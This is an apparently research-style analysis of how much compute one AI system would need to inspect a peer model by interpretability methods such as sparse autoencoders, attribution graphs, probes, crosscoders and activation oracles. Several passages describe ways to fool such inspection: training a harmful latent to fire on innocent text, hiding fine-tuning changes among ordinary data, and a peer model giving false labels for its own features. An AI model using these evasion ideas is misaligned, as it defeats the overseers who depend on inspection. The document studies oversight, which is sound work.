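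Some latents can be understood only by their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues describe one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words connected with reputation, although the passages that activate it have no simple pattern. EleutherAI found another that activates on function words and punctuation and raises the probability of "her" and "she". A harmful latent could look just as innocuous in a list of passages that activate it.

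The analyst has to intervene on such latents to label them. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's labels by observation and by intervention, and Paulo and colleagues cite it as showing that ordinary scores poorly predict the effects of intervening on a neuron. Their intervention score compares text the model generates with and without a change to the latent. Latents that scored badly on fuzzing tended to do slightly better on this test. With ten prompts per latent and two 100-token texts per prompt, generating the texts for 10^10 latents would take 4 × 10^25 FLOP on the reference model, or 8 per cent of the training compute.

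Short passages can also leave out text that affects a neuron or latent. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how far back in the text the causes of a neuron's activity lie in Llama 3.1 8B. The eight preceding tokens accounted for most of the activity only in the first three layers. Paulo and colleagues expected their 32-token passages to work badly for latents that depend on longer contexts, and left those latents for later work.

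### The compute needed for labels

Published prices fell quickly once researchers stopped using simulation. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million latents for GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of descriptions alone at $200 per million latents. At that price, describing 10^10 latents would cost $2 million. Scoring each description by both fuzzing and detection on 100 passages would add about $126 million. Token-by-token simulation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost about $22 billion.

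For an inspector, compute matters more than the price. A description takes roughly 1,000 to 1,500 tokens, so 5,000 tokens per latent leaves room for a light check. Reading them with a model of the reference size takes

10^10 latents × 5,000 tokens × 2 × 10^12 FLOP = 10^26 FLOP.

The table compares this with the more thorough kinds of scoring, using the token counts that Paulo and colleagues measured for 100 passages.

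| Procedure | Tokens per latent | Compute for 10^10 latents (FLOP) | Cost ratio | Cost ratio, labeller 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description with a light check | 5,000 | 10^26 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Fuzzing and detection | 37,000 | 7.4 × 10^26 | 1.5 | 0.015 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 105,000 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 4.4 | 0.04 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | 540,000 | 1.1 × 10^28 | 23 | 0.2 |

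If the labeller is as large as the peer, thorough scoring takes about as much compute as training the dictionaries. But much of the scorer's input is the same for every latent, and caching the model's computation on the repeated part would reduce the ratio for fuzzing and detection from 1.5 to about 0.5.

Using a smaller labeller saves far more compute. A labeller with 10 billion parameters, a hundredth of the reference model's count, would take 10^24 FLOP to describe all 10^10 latents, or about seven hours on the hypothetical cluster. Paulo and colleagues found that larger explainers wrote better descriptions, but the advantage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet over Llama 3.1 70B was small. An inspector could label everything with the small model, then use a large one to relabel the latents whose labels scored badly. Sending a tenth of the latents to a labeller of the reference size would take another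 10^25 FLOP, a ratio of 0.02. But this would miss any bad label that scores well, and the "stop" example shows how that can happen.

Longer passages would undo much of the saving. If each of the 40 examples had 1,000 tokens instead of 32, describing all the latents with a model of the reference size would take 8 × 10^26 FLOP, a ratio of 1.7.

Finding the examples takes little extra compute if the analyst saves them while training the dictionaries, because every activation already passes through the encoder then. A separate search can easily miss rare latents. In one 131,000-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, 15 per cent of the latents were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, cut into 256-token pieces.

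Even accurate labelling leaves an enormous number of errors. If 99 per cent of the labels are right, 100 million are wrong.

### Machines reading attribution graphs

Reading a graph is harder than labelling a latent because the analyst has to work out which latents act together and what they do in combination. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, automated the grouping with GPT-5 mini, a small commercial model. Their program describes each latent using five passages and the tokens the latent promotes. It then prompts the model to sort the 50 most influential latents into named groups based on their descriptions, and adds the remaining latents 50 at a time. Finally, the model merges similar groups and drops irrelevant ones.

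Patel and colleagues tested the program on graphs of Gemma 2 2B. On a pruned graph of about 585 latents, it used 728,000 tokens of input and 214,000 of output, at a cost of around 60 cents. They put the same job at one to two hours for a researcher, citing Lindsey and colleagues. A million tokens per graph is therefore a reasonable allowance for an inspector who caps each graph at 5,000 nodes and prunes it to about 500. With a reader of the reference size, a million such graphs take

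10^6 graphs × 10^6 tokens × 2 × 10^12 FLOP = 2 × 10^24 FLOP,

a cost ratio of 0.004, or 14 hours on the cluster. Part of this would be unnecessary for an inspector who already had a labelled catalogue and could look the descriptions up.

The program's token use grows roughly in proportion to the number of latents. A full graph of a 100-token prompt would have around 50,000 nodes left after pruning, a hundred times as many, so reading a million such graphs would raise the ratio to about 0.4. Reading the graphs would then take more compute than tracing them.

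#### How good the readings are

Patel and colleagues compared their program's groups of latents with human-made groups in 15 graphs. Given a description of a group, a model had to pick which of ten latents belonged to it. It succeeded 67 per cent of the time for human groups, 81 to 83 per cent for machine groups of similar size and 22 per cent for random groups. This test somewhat favours the program, which sorts latents by the same kind of description that the test uses. When the model had to recognise passages instead of latents, human and machine groups did about equally well.

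The program also analysed 100 questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In 97 of them, it found a group of latents for the intermediate step, such as Texas. In two of the other three, the right latents were in the graph but the program missed them. Suppressing the groups it found made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their strength made it more likely, so the groups did contribute to the answers.

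The results were worse for arithmetic, where the labels were too coarse to show the structure researchers already knew was there. The program ignores which layer and token each latent belongs to and how strongly the latents are connected, so it discards most of the graph's structure.

For every neuron in a circuit, Arora and colleagues' ADAG system calculates how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activity and how much the neuron raises each likely next token. It groups neurons whose contributions are similar, and language models then describe the groups and score the descriptions. On the Dallas task, machine descriptions of the groups' inputs scored 0.774 on average, compared with 0.779 for human descriptions. For the groups' effects on the output, machine descriptions scored 0.812 and human ones 0.648. ADAG has an advantage in this comparison because it writes several descriptions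 and keeps the one that scores best. Some machine descriptions also scored far below the average. For the inputs of a group that makes the model output "Austin", the machine description scored 0.437 and the human one 0.665.

ADAG also found groups of neurons behind a jailbreak that got Llama 3.1 8B to give harmful medical advice, and the researchers could use these groups to steer the model. This is closer to what an inspector needs than an explanation of how a model recalls capital cities. But the researchers already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain, and they chose the number of groups by hand.

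Intervention tests can also be automated. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) used fixed rules to group latents by their responses to a few short prompts about the concepts involved. It then tested the groups with 44,596 interventions that swapped one entity for another, and they did better than random groups and other groups with similar influence. The same number of runs on the reference model, with 100-token prompts, would take less than 10^19 FLOP.

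#### Searching without a question

The hardest job to automate is noticing something that nobody asked about. Patel and colleagues had their program annotate graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, and GPT-5.4, a larger model, rated how interesting each graph was. The researchers looked at the ten highest-rated graphs and thought two were interesting. In one, the text said that a highway "begins to follow the North", and latents for rivers were active before the text had mentioned any water. The model under study then wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so it had apparently planned ahead.

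A 1% yield is low but workable for an inspector. At that rate, a million graphs would produce 10,000 candidates, and using 100 million tokens on each would take only another 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Patel and colleagues report no check of the 990 graphs that the judge passed over, so it is unclear whether the rating step would discard the graph that matters most to an inspector.

The evidence from 2026 therefore supports using compute to replace routine human labour, but only for small models and fairly simple prompts. Both programs followed steps that researchers designed, so neither had to decide what to investigate or when an explanation was wrong. In 2023, OpenAI said it wanted models to form, test and revise hypotheses as a researcher would. There is plenty of compute to attempt this. With a compute ratio of 1 for reading alone, an inspector could use 240 million tokens on each of a million graphs,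 about 250 times as many as Patel and colleagues used.

Spending more tokens on repeated readings reduces random mistakes but not shared ones. If a model misreads a tenth of its graphs at random, taking the majority view of three independent readings lowers the error rate to 2.8 per cent. If all the copies misread the same tenth, the rate stays at 10 per cent however many copies are used. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so an inspector would do better to use different models or different methods.

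### Work that has to happen in order

Much of the analysis can run in parallel. Each layer's dictionary can train separately, labellers can work on every latent at once, and graphs for different prompts can be built independently. With enough chips, each of these jobs takes little longer than its slowest item. EleutherAI measured about three seconds per description for a compressed version of Llama 3 70B on one graphics card.

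Training a dictionary is different. The program processes a batch of activations, adjusts the weights, and needs the adjusted weights before it can start on the next batch. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues used batches of 4,096 activations. At that size, the 2 × 10^11 activations needed for 10^8 latents per layer take

2 × 10^11 / 4,096 = 4.9 × 10^7 steps.

If each step takes at least 50 milliseconds, the steps take at least 28 days. The 50-millisecond minimum is a guess, close to the 45 milliseconds that Lieberum and colleagues measured for a much smaller dictionary on eight chips. Adding chips divides the arithmetic further, but the chips have to exchange results at every step.

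The table compares this limit with the time the arithmetic takes when all 100 layers train at once. The actual time is at least the longer of the two.

| Latents per layer | Steps | Time at 50 ms per step | Arithmetic on the hypothetical cluster | Arithmetic on a site the size of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^7 | 4.9 × 10^6 | 2.8 days | 2.1 days | 3.3 hours |
| 10^8 | 4.9 × 10^7 | 28 days | 208 days | 14 days |
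| 10^9 | 4.9 × 10^8 | 280 days | 57 years | 3.8 years |

With 10^8 latents per layer on the hypothetical cluster, having to run the steps in order hardly matters, because each step contains about 370 milliseconds of arithmetic. On the larger site, the arithmetic would take 14 days, but running the steps in order would take 28, so the chips would be idle half the time.

The number of steps might grow less steeply than in the table. Templeton and colleagues found that as they increased compute, the best number of latents rose somewhat faster than the best number of training steps, though they warned that this could change at larger budgets.

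#### Larger batches

The obvious way to save time is to use larger batches. Each adjustment is an average over the batch, and a larger batch makes the average more accurate, so the program can make fewer and better adjustments. Eventually the average is accurate enough, and adding more activations to the batch barely improves it. A common approximation is

steps = T/B + T/B_c

where T is the number of activations needed with small batches, B is the batch size and B_c is the size at which the returns begin to fall off sharply. The total number of activations processed rises to T(1 + B/B_c).

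If B_c were 400,000, an illustrative figure, batches of about 41,000 would reduce the number of steps from 49 million to 5.4 million and add 10 per cent to the arithmetic. At 50 milliseconds each, those steps would take 3.1 days. Training on the larger site would then take about 15 days instead of 28. Batches of 400,000 would cut the minimum time to 14 hours but double the arithmetic. Training would still need at least 500,000 steps, or about seven hours, however large the batch.

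On the hypothetical cluster, larger batches would make training slower, because the arithmetic is already the limit and would increase.

Existing training schedules are also designed for many steps. McDougall and colleagues raised the sparsity penalty gradually over the first 50,000 steps. Training 10^8 latents per layer with batches of 4 million tokens would take about 550,000 steps, so the same increase would take up about a tenth of the training instead of a thousandth. Rare latents may tolerate large batches better than common ones. A latent active once in 100 million tokens appears in about one in every 24,000 batches of 4,096 tokens, so larger batches would average away few of its examples.

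Beginning with work that runs well in parallel can also save time, which is partly why McDougall and colleagues started their multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones.

#### Amdahl's law

An analyst who sees an odd connection in a graph intervenes on it and uses the result to choose the next experiment, so these experiments have to run in order. A chain of 1,000 such rounds, at ten minutes each, takes about seven days. More copies of the analyst can follow other leads in the meantime, but they can't shorten the chain by running its experiments in parallel.

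Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole job. If a share s of the work must happen in order and the rest divides evenly among n clusters, the job runs

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

times as fast as on one. Take an inspection that lasts 200 days on the hypothetical cluster, including a seven-day chain of experiments, so that s is 0.035.

| Clusters | Elapsed time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 days | 1 |
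| 2 | 104 days | 1.9 |
| 15 | 20 days | 10 |
| 100 | 8.9 days | 22 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 days | 28 |

With fifteen clusters, about the size of Colossus 2, the inspector gets two-thirds of the ideal speed-up. Going from 100 clusters to 1,000 saves less than two days. After that, only quicker experiments or a shorter chain would help. If each round took one minute instead of ten, the chain would take 17 hours. An inspector with fast chips would therefore finish sooner than one with the same total compute spread over many slow chips.

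The law assumes a fixed job, but inspectors can use extra hardware to do more work. With 1,000 clusters, they could trace a thousand times as many prompts in the same time, which is usually a better use of the machines than finishing slightly earlier. Extra hardware doesn't help much with problems that need exponentially more computation as they grow.

### Two systems inspecting each other

An inspector also needs its compute for ordinary work. If it uses a tenth of the hypothetical cluster for the inspection, training dictionaries with 10^8 latents per layer takes 5.7 years instead of 208 days.

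The peer may want to inspect the other system in return. Each side then supplies the compute for its own analysis, and an agreement that depends on both analyses has to wait for the slower one. If only one side inspects, the other can use its hardware for something else. The dictionaries take 208 days, and in that time the side that isn't inspecting could train a successor of the reference model's size, which takes 139 days.

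The number of analyses rises quickly with the number of systems. If ten systems each analyse the other nine, they perform 90 analyses. Sharing results would reduce this to ten, but each system would then have to rely on analyses done by others, or at least check them. Checking a sample takes much less compute than repeating the analysis. An inspector could retest a million of the 10^10 labels by fuzzing and detection with about 7 × 10^22 FLOP.

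Many copies of one peer need only one analysis if they all have the same weights. Confirming that two files of weights are identical is quick, since 10^12 weights at two bytes each take up only two terabytes. But having a copy of the weights does not prove that the peer is running on them, and mechanistic analysis cannot establish this. Copies with the same weights can also behave differently if they have different instructions or notes saved from earlier work.

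#### When the peer changes first

A slow analysis may describe a model that no longer exists. If the developer updates the peer every two months, an inspection that takes 208 days will finish after the third update. The inspector can avoid this by getting the developer to keep one version unchanged, which the developer may not want to do, or by carrying the analysis over to each new version.

Gemma Scope 2 offers some evidence that dictionaries carry over from one version of a model to another. McDougall and colleagues adapted existing dictionaries to the chat versions of Gemma 3, citing earlier work in which the reconstructions and the meanings of the latents held up after chat training. Because each updated dictionary starts from an old one, an analyst can compare a latent directly with its earlier counterpart.

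Suppose further training needs 5 per cent of the original activations. Updating dictionaries with 10^8 latents per layer would then take 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a ratio of 0.075, or about ten days on the cluster. If 5 per cent of the latents also needed new labels, a labeller of the reference size would use another 5 × 10^24 FLOP. An inspector could keep up with updates every two months by using about a fifth of the cluster permanently. The 5 per cent is an assumption, and a large update could need much more.

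Graphs carry over less safely, because an update can change how latents affect one another without changing what they respond to. The inspector therefore has to trace and test at least some prompts again. To choose them, it could run both versions on a billion 100-token prompts and trace the ones on which the activations differ most. These runs would take 4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the training compute.

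Chat training is also an ordinary, broad change that nobody tries to hide. According to McDougall and colleagues, it is an open problem whether SAEs can detect the traces of further training, so an updated dictionary could still miss a small, deliberate change.

### Whether a model can read its equal

OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued that AI should help to interpret AI, though they were writing about people overseeing models, not about two systems inspecting each other. OpenAI argued that future assistants should make future models easier to explain, because more capable explainer models wrote better descriptions. Anthropic suggested that AI assistance might be necessary to extend the analysis from prompts of tens of words to the thousands of words in a modern model's reasoning. It also presented transparency as a way to check whether a model is worthy of trust, which would also be a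 reason for one AI system to inspect another.

Judged on capability alone, a peer model should be very good at interpreting another model's mechanisms. It would have similar knowledge to the model it inspects, so it could recognise an obscure chemical reaction or programming trick that a human labeller would miss.

But OpenAI found that its method worked poorly on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain. If the explaining model and the model being explained both grow, the explainer becomes more capable but its task becomes harder, and these results don't show which effect is larger. OpenAI also suggested that some neurons may represent concepts people have no words for. Another AI might have such a concept, but its description could still be inadequate if it has to use human language.

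Paulo and colleagues give a more specific reason for doubt. To describe a latent by the inputs that activate it, the explainer has to work out roughly what the model computes before that latent, which may be very difficult when the model is highly capable and the task is hard. They expected some latents to stay easier to describe by their effects on the output, because the explainer needs to notice only a simple pattern in the text. For instance, a latent for "this proof has a gap" might depend on long mathematical reasoning but have the simple effect of making the model object.

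Most published tests provide little evidence of how well a model can analyse another of equal capability, because the model doing the analysis was much more capable than the one it analysed. GPT-4 labelled neurons in GPT-2, and GPT-5 mini grouped latents from a 2-billion-parameter model. ADAG comes closer to an equal match, using another 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned for the job, to describe what activates each group of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. On average, these descriptions scored almost as well as human ones. This is encouraging, but the result covers one simple task, and larger models wrote the descriptions of the outputs and the final summaries.

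The inspector could also have the peer label its own latents. Paulo and colleagues mention a method of inserting a latent's direction into the model's activations in place of a word, then asking the model what the word means. At 100 tokens per latent, labelling all 10^10 latents would take 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fiftieth of what a separate labeller of the same size would use. In one sense, the peer is better placed than any outside model to interpret its own representations, since its later layers already use them. However, a model that is concealing something might give false answers, and the inspector would still have to test the labels on text and by intervention.

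A hostile developer could also make outside labelling unreliable, for example by training the peer so that a harmful latent is active on a large amount of innocent text too. Innocent text would then fill the examples given to the explainer. Sampling passages from the latent's whole range of activity would not help if nearly all of them were innocent, and a million copies of the explainer would produce the same harmless label.

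## What a partial analysis costs and what it misses

Training dictionaries with 10^8 latents in every layer of the reference model takes one and a half times the peer's training compute, and even dictionaries that large would have no latents for many rare concepts. An inspector without that much compute has to leave something out. It can look at less text, ask narrower questions, study only what has changed since an earlier version, or deal only with peers whose developers made them easier to read.

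The table gives rough cost ratios for the reference model. The sections below explain the methods and the assumptions behind the figures.

| Method | Worked example | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Probes: classifiers for chosen properties | 1,000 properties, 10,000 labelled prompts each | 0.000004 |
| Domain-specific dictionaries: SAEs trained on one subject | 2.5 million latents per layer | 0.0009 |
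| Activation oracle: a model that answers questions about activations | One question about each of a billion prompts | 0.001 |
| Crosscoders: shared dictionaries for two versions of a model | 10^7 latents per layer | 0.03 |
| Parameter decomposition: splitting the weights into simple pieces | All layers | 5 to 50 |
| Weight-sparse model: one built with nearly all its weights at zero | Same capability as the reference model | 100 to 1,000, paid by the builder |

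### Dictionaries for one subject

A domain-specific SAE is an ordinary SAE trained on text about a single subject, such as deception or virology. Concepts from that subject come up far more often in such text, so a much smaller dictionary may have room for them.

Suppose a trigger phrase occurs once in 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. By the frequency rule, a general dictionary would need far more latents than the inspector could train to capture it. If the inspector instead collects 5 billion tokens on the right subject and the phrase occurs 2,000 times in them, its frequency is once in 2.5 million tokens, so 2.5 million live latents might be enough. Training dictionaries of this size in all 100 layers takes 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about three hours on the hypothetical cluster. This smaller dictionary would suffice only if the frequency rule depends on the SAE's training text and not on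 the model's, which is still uncertain.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised SAEs for rare concepts of this kind. To make one, the analyst can train an existing general dictionary further on the new text, train a small dictionary from scratch, or train a small one on whatever the general dictionary fails to reconstruct. Researchers compared these methods on one layer of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using school and college textbooks. Further training gave good reconstructions but hardly changed the latents, so it added almost no new concepts. Training on the remainder gave slightly worse reconstructions but found rarer latents, and people who didn't know which method had produced a latent judged these more specific to the subject.

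Rarer latents matter more to an inspector than a slightly better average reconstruction. But the method can't help with a subject the inspector never thought of. *Decoding Dark Matter* also cites evidence that SAE latents learned on shorter texts fail on longer ones, so an SAE trained on short passages might miss a mechanism that operates only late in a long conversation.

### Probes for chosen properties

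A probe is a small classifier that looks for one property in an activation x. The usual kind computes

p = σ(w · x + b)

where σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The analyst runs the model on examples with and without the property, then fits w and b to tell them apart. For the reference model, w has 30,000 numbers. Running 10,000 labelled prompts of 100 tokens through the model takes 2 × 10^18 FLOP, a twentieth of a second on the cluster, and fitting the probe takes very little more. Once trained, 1,000 probes in each of the 100 layers would add only 0.3 per cent to the compute for a forward pass.

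Probes are also hard to beat at detecting predefined properties. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared them with classifiers built on SAE latents across many datasets and found no consistent advantage for the SAEs. Mueller and colleagues similarly found that directions trained for a purpose predicted the effects of interventions better than SAE latents.

The main difficulty in training a probe is getting the right examples. To train one for deception, the inspector needs activations from the peer while it is deceiving someone, so it has to know when that happens. It could instruct the peer to lie instead, but the probe might then learn to detect obedience to such instructions. A probe can also succeed by detecting something that often accompanies the property, and its success doesn't show that the model uses the information. The most serious limitation is that probes can't find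 a property that nobody has named.

### Comparing a model with an earlier version

An inspector that already trusts an earlier version of the peer only has to explain what has changed, which is called model diffing. Subtracting one set of weights from the other takes almost no compute, but the result is a trillion small numbers with no indication of what they do.

A crosscoder gives a more readable comparison by learning one set of latents for both versions. It reads their activations on the same text and reconstructs each separately:

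f = σ(A_old x_old + A_new x_new + b)

x̂_old = D_old f + b_old

x̂_new = D_new f + b_new

Here σ sets negative values to zero. Each latent has one direction in D_old and another in D_new. The length of the new direction divided by the sum of the two lengths shows which versions have the latent. A value near 0.5 means that both do, and a value near 1 means that only the new one does.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to follow three models of about a billion parameters each through training. They trained 16,384 latents on 400 million tokens, using only the middle layer. Comparing the lengths of the latents' decoder vectors made it hard to pick out the latents that mattered for a given task, so they also estimated how much ablating each latent would affect the task at each checkpoint. In one model, a latent for prepositions had 99 per cent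 of its effect at the last of three checkpoints. The effect of a latent for the word "woman" was strong early, faded, then partly recovered.

A crosscoder for two versions has twice as many weights as an SAE with the same number of latents, so 10^7 latents per layer would give a cost ratio of 0.03 for the reference model. This is a large extrapolation, because it assumes about 600 times as many latents as Bayazit and colleagues' dictionary had.

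#### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave signs that are much easier to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), by Julian Minder and colleagues, is the main work on such signs. Their method subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompt. An automated investigator then interprets the difference, partly by adding it to the model's activations to see what the model writes.

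This method needs no dictionary, but it takes about 100 trial runs to find a good strength for the added difference. The traces may also be unusually clear because the fine-tuning was so narrow. Later experiments have mixed ordinary conversations into the fine-tuning data to make the test more realistic, and a developer could do the same to hide a change.

Model diffing compares two versions of a model, so it cannot show anything they share. If the same developer made both, a hidden behaviour could have been present in the first version, and the comparison would not reveal it. Finding it would require analysing the first version by other means. A crosscoder used for the comparison can also miss a real change if its training text never includes the input that triggers the changed behaviour.

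### Models that describe another model's activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations in plain language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt contains a question and several placeholder tokens. After the second layer, the program adds one of the studied model's activations at each placeholder:

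h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

where h is the oracle's own activation and v is the one under study. The division rescales every v to the same length as h. The oracle therefore sees the direction of v but not its size. If v is the difference between two versions of a model, the oracle can't tell a large change from a tiny one.

The oracle trained on about a million examples. In some, it answered questions about instructions given to the model. In others, it classified texts or predicted the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. The researchers then tested it on models with secrets, which it had never seen in training.

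One group of models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. For models that followed hidden instructions, it was right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent. The oracle still missed about four in five of the secret words, even though the researchers knew there was a secret and asked for it directly. On one of the three kinds of secret, prompting the model worked better than the oracle.

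#### Compute and errors

Training took 10 H100-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 hours on the newer H200 for a 70-billion-parameter one. For the reference model, training on 65 million tokens would take about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or 13 seconds on the cluster. Both published runs took three to four times as long as this kind of estimate predicts, but even ten times the estimate would be only a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the reference model itself. Asking one question about each of a billion 100-token prompts would take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or four hours.

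False alarms would soon become a bigger problem than compute. If the oracle wrongly reported deception on 1 per cent of a billion harmless prompts, the inspector would have 10 million reports to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that when published oracles were tested on safety tasks, about half of their free-text answers were too generic to verify. As a remedy, it describes sampling several answers and keeping only those that mostly agree. This should reduce random inventions but not mistakes the oracle makes every time.

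Some of those mistakes concern particular concepts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what the oracle can put into words, and studies fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for specific concepts. These blind spots matter to an inspector because the oracle is usually a copy of the model under study. Karvonen and colleagues built their oracles from the original models and used them on the fine-tuned ones. An inspector without a trusted original would have to build the oracle from the suspect peer, and the copy might keep a tendency to conceal something. Testing the oracle on known examples of a concept could reveal a blind spot, but only for concepts the inspector thinks to test.

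### Models built to be readable

Developers could save inspectors much of this work by training models that are easier to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

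The models learned to write Python code, and the researchers looked for circuits behind 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. On average, these circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The quotation-mark circuit had nine connections. Two neurons detected the opening mark and its type, and an attention head copied the type to the end of the string. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many single weights in such models had an understandable role, which was not true of ordinary models.

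Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an ordinary model with the same capability. Part of the difference comes from hardware. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second in its circuits for dense tables of numbers and about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. The faster circuits handle scattered weights inefficiently. Better programs could narrow the gap, but the researchers don't expect to close it.

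The developer, rather than the inspector, has to supply this compute. A sparse equivalent of the reference model would take between 38 and 380 years to train on the hypothetical cluster, and running it would also take far more compute. This would put a developer who wanted others to trust its model at a large disadvantage. Gao and colleagues suggest a sparse model at the level of GPT-3 as a goal, which would take between 9 and 91 days to train on the cluster if the same multiples apply. But they have found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

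Even readable models take work to analyse. The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In harder tasks, some neurons still served several unrelated functions.

An inspector whose peer is an ordinary model can't benefit directly, but it could train a sparse model to imitate the peer. Gao and colleagues did this on a small scale using bridges, which translate activations between the two models at every layer. When they changed a quotation-mark neuron in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other kind of mark. They suggest reducing the compute needed by imitating a large model only on a narrow range of text, such as text involving deception or refusals. The inspector would then learn little from the sparse copy about how the peer behaves on other text.

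### Splitting up the weights

Researchers use parameter decomposition to look for an ordinary model's mechanisms in its weights, without training a replacement for any layer. Early versions needed too much compute to run on language models. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the method more efficient but still tested it only on small artificial models.

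The largest published attempt seems to be that of Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Each table of weights W becomes a sum of simple pieces and a remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

Each piece reads from one direction, v, and writes to another, u. Training pushes the remainder Δ towards zero and the number of pieces the model needs for each token as low as possible.

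A second network predicts each piece's importance for each token on a scale from 0 to 1. The program then weakens or removes the unimportant pieces and checks that the model's output stays almost the same. Some of these tests choose the pieces at random, while others search for the combination that changes the output most.

Testing combinations of pieces rules out an analysis that reproduces the model's answers without revealing anything about how the model works. Such an analysis could have a separate piece for every text in the training data, each made to give the right answer on its own text when all the others are absent. It would reproduce the model perfectly on those texts, but it would fail as soon as the program left in some of the supposedly irrelevant pieces.

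#### What the pieces explain

The decomposition had about 10,000 pieces in use, and an average of 205 mattered for each token. Many of the pieces had understandable roles, including those in attention, where several heads often shared one computation. Having understandable pieces in attention is an advantage over attribution graphs, which leave out why attention moved information from one token to another.

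But the pieces reproduced the model imperfectly. With unimportant pieces weakened at random, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 27 per cent of its training. With only the important pieces left, it did about as well as it had after 8 to 12 per cent. The damage was more serious when a search picked harmful combinations of unimportant pieces to weaken. After 20 search steps the output was still somewhat similar to the original, but after 160 it was completely different, so some supposedly unimportant pieces can matter a great deal in combination.

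Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring a decomposition to resist every combination would be too strict, because a search can exploit tiny amounts of noise in mechanisms the model isn't really using. They don't know how much resistance is enough, so an inspector can't tell whether a damaging combination is an artefact or part of a mechanism the decomposition missed.

#### Compute for the decomposition

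Based on the published settings, training the network that predicts importance took about 10^20 FLOP, about five times the 2 × 10^19 or so needed to train the model under study. The network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model. The researchers trained it on 13 billion tokens, and each training step also ran altered versions of the model four times.

At a ratio of 5, analysing the reference model would take nearly two years on the hypothetical cluster. The ratio could easily be higher, because the small model was trained on nearly 800 tokens per parameter, ten times as many as the reference model, which makes the compute for its analysis look small relative to its training compute. If a decomposition needs a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the ratio for the reference model would be close to 50. Both figures assume that the method works at 15,000 times the scale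 anyone has tried.

Working from the weights may not expose a dormant mechanism. The pieces and the remainder add up to the whole model, so the mechanism must be somewhere in that sum, but not necessarily in a piece that anyone examines. Bushnaq and colleagues counted a piece as in use only if its average importance was above one in a million, which excluded about 29,000 of the 38,912 pieces. A mechanism that mattered on one token in a billion would be among the excluded pieces, unless it never separated from the remainder.

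### Whether partial understanding is enough

Researchers disagree about whether the field should still aim for complete coverage. Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued in posts from 2025 that complete reverse-engineering is the wrong target and researchers should judge tools by how well they perform practical tasks. Others think only a much more complete account can rule out hidden aims.

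The comparisons with simple methods support DeepMind's view. Probes detect known properties about as well as SAE classifiers and take far less compute. An activation oracle takes seconds of cluster time to train and found secrets that more elaborate methods missed. Even Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition did not clearly outperform fine-tuning in a practical test. They edited one piece of it by hand to change which character the model used in emoticons. Fine-tuning on 947 examples made the change with fewer side effects, although fine-tuning on only ten disturbed unrelated text more than the hand edit did.

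The best evidence for more ambitious work is that a detailed explanation can predict failures nobody has looked for. One of Gao and colleagues' sparse models had to close a nested list with the right number of brackets, either one or two. They found that it averaged a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and predicted that a long enough list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. Long lists did cause the mistake, which a probe for nesting depth would have given no reason to expect. They also caused it in ordinary models of similar ability.

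Complete coverage is also more likely to find things the inspector doesn't know to look for. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends SAEs for this purpose. The comparisons with probes are therefore less damaging than they seem, because a probe can detect only a property that someone has already named and labelled examples of.

For an inspector with a limited budget, DeepMind's approach is the more sensible way to look for known dangers. But showing that a model has no dangerous mechanisms would require complete coverage, which no existing method provides for a large model. Combining probes, dictionaries, crosscoders and oracles helps less than it might appear to, because they all depend on activations and can all miss the same dormant mechanism.

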